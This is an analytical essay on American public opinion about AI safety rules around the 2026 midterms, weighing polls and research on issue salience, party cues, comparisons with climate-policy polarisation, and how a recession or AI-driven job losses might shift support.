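Before the 2026 midterms, several writers expected AI to matter a great deal. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, thought Trump's order against state AI rules defied voters in both red and blue states and would set up a new ideological fight for Congress. Bove (2026), in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*, described a voter "techlash" in which candidates such as the Texas Democrat James Talarico called for stricter rules on AI and data centres. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cited Abigail Spanberger, who won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 after campaigning for data centres to pay more of the cost of electricity.

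The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), notes that politicians of both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, its effect on utility bills, and children's use of chatbots. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judges that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

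Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. Voters may have rewarded candidates who wanted rules, or the pro-safety groups may have happened to back more Democrats in a very good year for the party. Even if no voter had AI in mind, politicians who notice the result may become less afraid of the industry's money.

The campaigns mostly focused on subjects that people can see in their own lives, such as jobs, bills and children's phone use. Testing frontier models before release wasn't prominent. So the midterms are decent evidence that AI has become an ordinary political subject, but weak evidence that many people will base their vote on AI safety rules.

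### Should supporters of rules want more attention?

If 80% of people support AI safety rules but few of them care much, it seems obvious that advocates should try to make them care. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for this, citing research showing that campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns put those issues on the political agenda. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests mostly decide it, and that in Washington this favours the AI industry. They point to the cryptocurrency lobby, which AI companies and investors are now copying by setting up political spending groups (super PACs).

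Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, is even more hopeful. He thinks public concern could give the next president reason to slow AI development, and he wants people to start work on candidates now. A commenter replied that AI "isn't on the scoreboard", citing a poll in which only 7% of voters named immigration as their top issue and AI didn't appear at all. He expected arguments about immigration and visas to get more attention than job losses from AI, and thought that hacking incidents affect too few people to count. Herd conceded that AI's salience is low now, but pointed out that if 7% is enough to be a major issue, AI doesn't have far to rise, and that opinion moved extremely fast just before the COVID lockdowns.

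Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that more public attention to AI would help. In *Seductive Salience*, he doesn't deny that attention would bring political force, but he thinks the force would come from other concerns. He expects that once people care about AI and jobs, they'll blame AI for unemployment whatever caused it, and politicians will attach AI to the causes they already had. In his words, "High-salience AI politics is high-volatility AI policy", and the price of groceries may end up shaping the law more than anything AI systems do.

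Leicht's best evidence is the fight over freezing state AI laws. Nashville musicians, people who fear that AI will end the world and various others joined to defeat the freeze. They only had to agree that they disliked it, and the same coalition now has no shared answer about what the law should require. Leicht concludes that high salience works well for blocking policies and for passing big redistribution that would never pass quietly. He thinks it works badly for frontier safety rules or a treaty with China, where a clumsy version could be worse than nothing.

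Leicht also criticises a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to another commenter on Herd's post, it would ban the construction of data centres and the export of AI chips until Congress had passed a long list of laws, including worker protections and a review of models before release. Leicht says even would-be supporters now defend the bill only as a way to "send a message". He would prefer technical compromises worked out before the public pays attention, with the threat of later public anger giving companies a reason to accept them.

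There is some support for this in the states. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, when AI was near the bottom of Blue Rose's list, so binding rules are possible even when the public gives AI low priority. But the governor had vetoed a stricter version, and quiet negotiation in Washington has mostly produced voluntary arrangements. Leicht admits that if companies oppose every compromise, it is rational for advocates to make AI a bigger public issue instead, and that he is somewhat uneasy about keeping the public out of it for a few years. He and the advocates disagree largely about whether the industry would accept binding rules that it could probably defeat, and the record so far suggests that it usually wouldn't.

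Trippenbach and colleagues also disagree with many of their own allies about what to tell people. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise. Extinction did worst in every demographic group. They give three reasons:

- People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and get defensive when somebody makes them.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself sounds like fiction.
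- People remember and care about things that connect to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Internet searches suggest that people pay more attention to AI once its effects are concrete. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that families linked to chatbots. A poll result in Jain's article fits this pattern. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already in use.

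The obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did move the public. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities. Herd would reply that people will experience AI too, and that a takeover will stop sounding like science fiction once they deal with a system that seems as smart and independent as they are.

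The evidence favours starting with jobs and children, at least for getting attention. But worry about a child's chatbot might produce a law about children's chatbots and nothing else. Trippenbach and colleagues hope this worry will grow into demand for broader rules, but their message test doesn't show that it does. Leicht would expect it not to. In a second essay, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, he adds that growing public attention to AI can fade if no popular policy is ready.

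### Why lawmakers can accept an argument that voters reject

In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% chose AI or data centres (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans), while 93% chose the cost of living. The staff judged voters' priorities fairly well, since a few weeks later 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues.

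Suppose a senator from a state with a million voters blocks an AI testing bill. If 6% of voters care strongly about AI and four in five of those want rules, 48,000 voters might punish the senator for it and 12,000 might reward it. If half of each group already votes for the senator and one in ten would switch over this issue, the senator loses 2,400 votes and gains 600. Each switch also changes the opponent's total, so the margin shrinks by 3,600 votes, or about a third of a percentage point. That would decide only a very close race. If AI mattered to 60% of voters, the same vote would shrink the margin by over three and a half points.

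Companies can make the race argument directly to the people who decide, whether to a senator in a meeting or to the White House in a written submission, as OpenAI did in 2025. Lawmakers on defence and intelligence committees hear about China all the time, so they are likely to find the argument more plausible than the average voter does. Companies can also spend money against lawmakers who ignore it, and Leicht describes a possible Congress "paralysed by fear" of that spending. In the equation, all of this works through Z, which salience doesn't reduce.

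The race argument can lose four to one in a Fox News poll and still help to stop a federal law, because lawmakers can go against public opinion if they believe that voters won't remember in November.

Neither party is yet under much pressure to become the one voters trust on AI. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post (Ipsos, 2026), 49% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI better, the highest share for any of 13 issues. But if AI becomes something people vote on, lawmakers will have to make the China argument to voters as well as to each other.

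## Whether party leaders turn AI rules into a partisan issue

Most Republicans and most Democrats favour AI safety rules, partly because their leaders haven't yet taken clear opposite sides. That could change quickly, because Trump now attacks the idea of guardrails and a Democratic Congress will write the bills from January 2027. If Republican voters come to see safety rules as a Democratic cause, many may stop supporting them without thinking much about China.

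### How party cues work

A party cue is a signal from party leaders about which position their party takes. Few people have time to study a bill about frontier models, so a Republican who trusts Trump on taxes and immigration can adopt his view of the bill, and a Democrat can do the same with a Democratic leader.

AI is an unfamiliar issue, and cues from party leaders matter most on such issues because people have little else to go on. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy to choose among three explanations of how systems like ChatGPT work. Only 24% chose the right one, less than the 33% expected from guessing.

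In an experiment published in 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 messages on 4,531 American partisans. The messages gave arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants were told that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well on people who had been told their leader disagreed as on people who hadn't. Participants seemed to treat the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of information and add them together.

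This suggests that a Republican who learns that Trump opposes an AI testing rule will probably become less supportive of it, but a good argument for the rule will still move them part of the way back. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock 2011) found that when people had some information about a policy, that information affected their views at least as much as cues from their party's leaders.

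Outside experiments, the evidence is mixed. *Do voters follow?* reports on a survey in which Norwegians were interviewed four times before, during and after their government proposed a ban on street begging in 2014. Party cues had modest effects, and voters didn't automatically follow a party that changed its position. But Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard found that when a Danish party reversed its position on two welfare issues, its voters changed their minds quickly and substantially.

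How many people a party leader can sway also depends on what people already think, as Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue about foreign policy. Because about 80% of voters favour AI rules, a leader who attacks the rules could change many more minds than one who endorses them.

### How climate change split the parties

Climate change began with almost no party gap. Since 1997, Gallup has asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun. These are the approximate shares who said yes:

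| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 50% | 50% | almost none |
| 2008 | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 2021 | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

Party leaders didn't start out on opposite sides of climate change either. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in 1988 to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound America without also binding developing countries such as China. Both parties accepted this climate version of the race argument while their voters still agreed with each other.

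The split widened as the parties moved apart. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto climate treaty in 2001, while Al Gore, the Democrat he had beaten, became the best-known climate campaigner. John McCain, the Republican candidate in 2008, still supported a limit on emissions. In 2009, only eight House Republicans voted for a Democratic bill to create one. The bill passed the House, but the Senate never voted on it.

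Democrats' views on climate change at first shifted more than Republicans' did, by about 25 points compared with 10 between 1997 and 2008. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who studied decades of news coverage, argued in 2021 that Republican voters were largely reacting against Democratic politicians, whose warnings were more prominent in the news than Republican doubts, rather than following their own leaders. If so, a party can push the other side's voters away from a policy by championing it.

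Belief in global warming still grew nationally, from about half of Americans to about six in ten, but the partisan split made laws harder to pass. The largest federal climate law, passed in 2022, got no Republican votes.

### How far apart the parties are on AI

The party gap on AI depends heavily on the question. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans said regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation (Balara). In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That gap is much wider, but people could also treat the second question as a chance to judge Trump's government.

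Republicans are no less worried than Democrats about the most extreme danger, that humans lose control of powerful AI systems. In June 2026 the communications firm Narrative Strategies asked registered voters to pick their concerns about AI from a list, and 50% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats chose this one. The poll included about 460 people from each party, so the difference could be due to chance.

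| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Worried about losing control of AI | 44% | 50% |
| Extremely or very important that America leads | 34% | 54% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 74% | 61% |
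| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 65% | 53% |

The last two rows come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In 2024, when Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, that share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats.

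The reversal was visible soon after Trump took office. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so. People seem to be rating whoever runs the government, much as Coggins and colleagues think they guess at policy from the president's party. The parties could therefore swap places again under a Democratic president.

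Democrats distrust the government more than Republicans do but also favor regulation more, so distrust is not the same as opposition to rules. It could still affect which rules people want. A Democrat might support independent testing but oppose a licensing office run by Trump's appointees, and a Republican might feel the same under the next Democratic president. Support for rules that rely on independent experts should shift less when the presidency changes parties.

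Opinion of AI itself is becoming more partisan. Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had grown more positive and Democrats' favourable opinion had almost disappeared, according to a Washington Times (2026) report on the Axios Harris survey of company reputations. Anderson and Bishop found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party in those years, but by June 2025 the share of them who were more concerned than excited was 50%, nine points lower than in 2023.

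Republicans have become more comfortable with AI while a president from their party promotes it. They seem to be following his lead, although they may also have changed their minds as they used the technology. So far, their support for AI rules hasn't shifted in the same way.

### Which party people trust

Other polls show that neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In March 2026, 20% of voters told NBC News that Republicans would handle AI better, 19% named Democrats, 33% said neither was good at it and 24% saw no difference, according to The Greek Courier (2026). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, as Labow reports.

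In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Some polls favour the Democrats on AI. When Fox News (2026) made voters choose in April, 51% picked Democrats and 46% Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gives the party a significant advantage among the 1,074 likely voters it surveyed in mid-September. In the same survey, 64% wanted government regulation of AI and 26% wanted to leave it to the free market. The Democratic advantage is notable because Rasmussen's polls have often favoured Republicans more than other firms' polls have. But AP-NORC surveyed all adults a week later and found the parties level.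 Democrats probably have a small lead that depends on who is surveyed and whether they can choose "neither".

Most voters trust one party more than the other on climate change. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 45% trusted Democrats more, 26% trusted Republicans more and only 14% trusted neither. People are less likely to follow a party's cue when they doubt that either party knows what it is doing, so AI rules have some protection from becoming a partisan issue because many voters trust neither party on AI.

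### What leaders are telling their supporters

Trump has given Republicans a strong cue to oppose AI rules. Boudreaux (2026), in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, reports that he attacked the very idea of AI guardrails on 14 September and that some congressional Republicans followed him. But he has at times accepted some guardrails, and other Republicans contradict him.

On the same day, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Axios of rules for frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). That week Trump dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax", while more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri,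 usually a close ally of Trump, goes further and has made opposition to the industry a populist cause. *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (Raw Story, 2026) describes the conflict.

Republicans in the states have also resisted Trump's efforts to limit state AI rules. In 2025 his allies tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and 17 Republican governors objected. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, also opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws and proposed an AI "bill of rights", which failed. In Utah, the administration told state Republicans that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), which describes both disputes,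 reports that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of AI.

Religious leaders offer another cue. *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, describes a survey in which more voters agreed with strongly worded statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen, the investor whose firm funded the campaign against SB 1047. The institute opposes a freeze on state laws and may have chosen statements that suited its case. Still, a religious Republican who wants limits on AI can find respected people on that side.

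Democratic leaders are also divided. Some want to compromise with Republicans and others want sweeping regulation, and in June a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Voters in both parties are therefore hearing differing messages from their own side, which should make each message less persuasive.

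### Whether the race argument will split the voters

Several findings suggest that AI rules could become a partisan issue. Republicans care more than Democrats about America leading in AI. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 29% of Democrats called it unimportant, compared with 14% of Republicans. The China polls by Fox News and Change Research also found Republicans more willing than Democrats to put speed first. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted America to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

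A leader might easily close the last of these gaps. In *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 77% of Republican voters favoured Trump negotiating a particular kind of agreement with China and 9% were opposed. ARI campaigns for AI rules, and its question differed from the Fox News one. But it named Trump as the negotiator, which may have reassured Republicans who would otherwise prefer to act alone. If Trump made such a deal, his cue to Republican voters would favour limits.

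For now, the evidence against a partisan split is stronger. Most Republicans want rules even when they hear about the drawbacks. In ARI's poll, 81% said the government should be able to delay the release of an AI system that national security experts considered a serious cyber or biological threat, and 8% said no. That rule appeals to people who worry about China as well as people who worry about AI.

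Republican support for more regulation rose by five points between the two Annenberg surveys, though that may be chance. Both surveys came before Trump's attacks in September, but in an AP-NORC poll about ten days after those attacks, most Republicans still thought AI was moving too quickly.

Few Republicans seem to think AI will help America compete with China. When Annenberg asked early in 2026 what effect AI would have on that competition, 4% of Republicans expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one, though some of the 40% may have meant that AI would make the rivalry more dangerous. More than half of Republicans also lack confidence in AI companies.

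An argument without a party label may even bring people closer together. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment with 11,418 people, who read a statement by an invented politician who expected AI to help the economy, one by a politician who expected it to destroy jobs, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted government action by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who already liked AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, and people who disliked it responded more to the optimistic one, so their views converged. The statements were about jobs and didn't name a party. The results suggest that the race argument will divide voters mainly if they come to see it as a Republican argument.

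The parties may be more likely to split over the type of rule than over China. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and a study of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that early laws got bipartisan support because neither party had claimed AI as its issue and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Agreement narrowed as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, lobbying became better organised, and bills became tougher. A new federal licensing agency would revive the old argument about the size of government, probably more than a testing rule that uses outside experts would.

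Even a severe partisan split would leave the most popular rules with majority support. Suppose Republicans are 45% of voters, and Trump's opposition cuts their support for putting the public first from 77% to 47%, while other voters' support doesn't change. Overall support would fall by 30 × 0.45 = 13.5 points, from 80% to about 66%. That is still a large majority, though it would no longer include most Republicans. The same drop would leave national-security testing without a majority. But a 30-point fall would be extreme. On global warming, the Republican share fell by about 20 points in 24 years.

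### What a Democratic Congress could change

Until now Democrats have mostly criticised Trump's AI policy from the minority. From January 2027 they will choose which bills reach a vote and whom to call to hearings, so news about AI rules will feature more Democratic politicians. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, this coverage could put some Republican voters off the rules even if Republican leaders say nothing new.

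Democrats can reduce this risk by sharing the credit with Republicans. They can't override a Trump veto without Republican votes, so the sponsors of a serious bill have a practical reason to recruit someone like Hawley or Thune. Voters couldn't simply follow their party on a bill with prominent sponsors from both, as they could on a sweeping Democratic bill that Trump vetoed. Some Democrats might still prefer the vetoed bill because they could campaign on it in 2028.

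AI companies could also complicate a party fight over AI rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes industry leaders warning of harm while Washington declines to act. Oil companies, by contrast, spent years disputing the case for climate policy. A Republican senator who hears the head of an AI company ask for rules will find it harder to call those rules an attack on business. But an endorsement from an AI company might not impress voters, who mostly distrust these companies, and other parts of the industry will keep spending money to oppose rules.

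Trump cannot run again in 2028, so Republicans will soon choose a new leader, whose position on AI may differ from his. If that person talks about AI as Hawley does, the message Republican voters hear from their party could shift in favour of rules within two years. If the Republican nominee campaigns on beating China and the Democrat campaigns on safety, voters will have a clear choice between the parties on AI for the first time.

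## What an economic shock would do

In an ordinary recession, Americans would probably become less willing to make sacrifices for AI safety rules, though most would still want them. If people blamed AI for job losses, they would probably ask the government to do more about AI. But much of that demand would be for rules that protect jobs, and a law against replacing staff with AI would not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

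### The environment in the 2008 recession

Researchers know most about how recessions affect support for environmental rules, which also protect the public by restricting companies. Since 1984, Gallup has asked Americans whether they would protect the environment even at the risk of curbing economic growth, or put growth first even if the environment suffers to some extent. Between 1985 and 2000, an average of 66% chose the environment, according to Gallup's *Americans' Emphasis on Environmental Protection Shrinks* (2021). The recession that began at the end of 2007 reversed the result:

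| Year | Environment first | Growth first |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 55% | 37% |
| 2009 | 42% | 51% |
| 2012 | 41% | 49% |
| 2021 | 50% | 42% |
| 2026 | 58% | 34% |

Gallup's *Americans* reports that 2009 was the first time in the question's 25-year history that a majority chose growth. Growth stayed ahead until 2013, and the share choosing the environment was still only 46% in 2015, before reaching 65% in 2019. The latest figures, from Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*, again show the environment clearly ahead.

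When Americans are asked whether to put the environment or economic growth first, their answers follow unemployment closely. Gallup found in 2021 that growth had led only when unemployment was above 7%, and that the environment had won a majority only when unemployment was below 6%. Other things matter too. The share choosing the environment fell from 70% in January 2000 to 47% in 2003, a period that included a mild recession and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

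Jacobe (2012), in *Americans Still Prioritize Economic Growth Over Environment*, calculated that the gap between the shares of people prioritizing growth and the environment moved 26 points towards growth from 2007 to 2012. Each person who switches lowers one share and raises the other, so this corresponds to about 13 in every 100 people switching. The gap moved 32 points among Republicans, 30 among Democrats and 25 among independents.

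### Whether the recession or the politicians caused it

Concern about climate change also fell after 2008. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that the recession was the main cause. They used more than thirty years of American polls, along with some European ones, and judged that party politics couldn't explain such a sudden fall. In *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions* (2018), Benegal found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to deny that humans cause climate change if they felt at economic risk. Rising local unemployment had a similar effect.

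Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, as Aton (2020) describes in *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* They had interviewed about 1,000 people in 2008 and again in 2011, and checked whether those hit harder by the recession lost more of their belief in climate change or gave climate policy a lower priority. They measured hardship by people's own accounts, local unemployment and house prices, and none of these made a significant difference. Instead, support for climate policy tended to fall where people's own member of Congress had started voting against environmental measures.

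This panel study is the better evidence on why individuals changed their minds about climate change. Ordinary polls interview different people each year, and in 2009 a recession, a new Democratic president and a climate bill all arrived at about the same time. A panel can separate their effects by comparing each person's answers over time. But about half of the original participants dropped out before 2011, and a sample of 1,000 can miss small effects. Members of Congress may also have been following their voters rather than leading them.

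A bigger limitation for AI rules is that the panel compared people who suffered a lot with people who suffered little, so it could miss a change of mood that affected everyone, including people with safe jobs who watched the news. It also asked about belief and priority, whereas Gallup asked people to choose between two things they wanted. Democratic voters moved towards growth about as much as Republicans did, even though Democratic leaders were promoting a climate bill at the time. A recession can explain that more easily than party cues can.

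The pandemic was a smaller test. Between March 2020 and March 2021, the share putting the environment first fell from 36% to 22% among Republicans and from 81% to 71% among Democrats. Republicans may have been reacting to Joe Biden, who had just taken office with an environmental agenda. Democrats had less reason to react against him, though some may have felt less urgency because they trusted him to protect the environment.

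Both research camps are therefore probably right about different things. Recessions make people in both parties less willing to accept a cost, and party leaders influence whether their voters still believe there is a problem. The economist Matthew Kahn, whose work had linked the recession to lower support for climate policy, told Aton that recessions distract people from long-term issues rather than turning them into climate deniers.

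### What a recession would do to AI rules

The AI polls most like Gallup's environmental question are those that ask people to choose between rules and speed or innovation. If support for rules in these polls also fell by 13 points, the 80% who chose rules over speed in Gallup's 2025 survey would become 67%, and the 62% who preferred strict rules to faster innovation in Change Research's survey would become 49%. A bad recession could therefore reduce support about as much as the questions about China did in Gingrich's survey. The environmental record suggests the drop could also last for several years.

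An economic shock would probably reduce support for AI safety rules less than it reduced support for climate policy. Opponents of the 2009 climate bill talked mostly about energy prices, which every household pays. A testing rule for frontier models would cost a few very large companies money, and families would not see that cost on their bills.

But people do associate AI with growth. In October 2026 the polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults about AI for a new monthly index. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that positive answers outnumbered negative ones on only one of six subjects, faster economic growth, where the gap was 10 points. A politician could tell voters in a recession that AI is one of the few industries still growing and that rules would stop it. Republicans would probably be the most receptive, since the AP-NORC poll found them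 more likely than Democrats to call growing the economy highly important (Fortune).

A recession would also distract people from AI. In April 2020, Leiserowitz expected views on climate change to hold steady while voters turned their attention to the economy. If the same happened with AI, support for safety rules might hardly change in polls, but lawmakers would have even less reason to fear voters who want the rules.

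### When people blame AI for lost jobs

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. The share was 50% among Democrats, 41% among independents and 32% among Republicans.

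When the CivicScience survey asked whether AI would create more jobs, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 30 points. This weakens the case for putting growth first. Someone who expects AI to make the country richer but leave fewer people in work has little reason to give up safety rules for that growth.

Labow reports that protecting workers matters to about as many people as keeping AI under human control. People don't always separate the two worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity.

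Demand for regulation has risen along with worry about jobs. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% want more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% want less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but it found majorities in favour among Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) as well as Democrats (74%). Worry about jobs is only one possible cause, because there was also a run of AI security breaches in the same months.

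Some people who ask for AI regulation mean job protection. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) sorted 4,402 comments about what the government should do about economic change caused by AI. The largest group, 36.2%, called for regulation, while 14.9% wanted education and training and 11.5% wanted help for people changing jobs. One person who asked for regulation wanted it "to limit as many job losses as possible". A poll question about "more regulation of AI" would count that person as a supporter of rules, though they might not care about tests for dangerous capabilities.

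Experiments can show whether news of job losses actually causes people to want more from the government. They give mixed results:

- Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their own occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. This changed the levels of taxation and government handouts that the workers preferred.
- Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, gave Americans a story about automation, and their support for government intervention did not rise. They didn't find automation especially unfair to workers, and they thought companies were entitled to do it.
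- In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a politician's warning of job losses did raise support for government action.

Political scientists have also tested the effect on support for AI regulation directly, by showing people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work and then asking them about regulating AI. They expected the news to increase support for regulation, especially among people whose own kind of work it described, but it had only a modest effect.

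The first two results may differ because of how personal the information was. A figure for your own occupation is harder to ignore than a story about somebody else's. Ladreit's study also dates from December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, and people may find automation less fair when it affects office jobs. Reading about layoffs in a survey is a much weaker experience than losing a job, so real job losses could have larger effects than any of these experiments found.

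It is clearer what people would demand after an economic shock than how strong that demand would be. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports, from surveys in four countries, that workers who thought AI was likely to replace them tended to want more redistribution of income and to see AI's political effects as more harmful. The author stresses that this correlation does not show cause, but it fits Golin and Rauh's experiment, in which the response was about taxes and handouts.

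A wave of AI job losses could therefore help safety rules, because angry voters would trust AI companies even less and lawmakers would be looking for a bill to pass. But lawmakers could also pass job protections instead of safety rules. Suppose Congress required employers to give six months' notice before replacing staff with AI, and paid for retraining. Many people would then feel that the government had acted on AI, and the share saying it had done "too little" would fall, as the thermostatic model predicts, even though frontier companies could still release a model without any outside test. Supporters of testing would do better if the same law covered both jobs and testing, although a larger bill also gives opponents more to attack.

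### The first signs in autumn 2026

Autumn 2026 brought mild versions of both shocks. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

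The same month, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers suggest AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring just after the pandemic could also explain part of the gap.

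According to the same estimate, the gap came from companies not hiring people, rather than from layoffs. That should slow the political reaction. When a factory closes, reporters know when and where it happened and can interview the several hundred people who lost their jobs, but a graduate who can't find work doesn't know whether AI is the reason.

Most of the year's best polls came too early to catch a reaction to the fall in share prices. AP-NORC interviewed people in late September, and Navigator published its results on 21 October. CivicScience finished on 26 October, when chip shares had already begun to fall but before the worst day for the Nasdaq. CivicScience is due to publish its index on the first Friday of every month from December, which will allow a comparison. However, the index covers support for AI development and new data centres, not safety rules. Navigator's question would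 be a better test if the pollsters repeated it with the same wording.

A fall in share prices without many layoffs probably won't change support for rules much. If it does, it could weaken support by convincing people that the industry had exaggerated what AI can do. They would then see less reason to test for dangerous capabilities, even though the models would be as capable as they were before the crash. A crash would also leave AI companies with less money to spend on opposing rules.

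### Whom people would blame

Opponents of AI rules could blame a crash on regulation, and they already have some reporting to cite. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors in November worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, but also about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. If shares are still falling when the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, some politicians will connect the two.

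Most of the public probably wouldn't believe that AI safety rules had caused an economic shock. Laws that mostly require safety plans and incident reports are a weak explanation for a market crash. People also tend to blame whoever is running the country. *Americans' evaluations of the economy remain negative* (Oliphant, 2026) reports that only 24% of Americans rated the economy as excellent or good in July 2026, and that six in ten said Trump's economic policies had made it worse. Most people also don't assume that rules are bad for business. In a February 2026 poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans thought stricter environmental standards would help the economy than thought they would hurt it.

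Republicans are the most likely to accept the over-regulation explanation. Mildenberger pointed out to Aton that Republicans' opinion of the economy improved when Trump took office, even though little had changed. From January 2027, Republicans will be able to blame a Democratic Congress for a recession, and Democrats will be able to blame Trump. If each party blames the other, the gap between them on AI rules could widen.

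Voters could more plausibly blame China for a shock, because a Chinese success has already caused one. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, the American chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. Most voters still wanted strict rules two months later, but the shock was short and few people lost their jobs because of it. If Chinese companies took customers from American ones for years and layoffs followed, voters would see for themselves the harm that people who make the race argument predict. To turn against safety rules, they would still have to believe that the rules caused the harm, and they could as easily blame the companies for spending badly.

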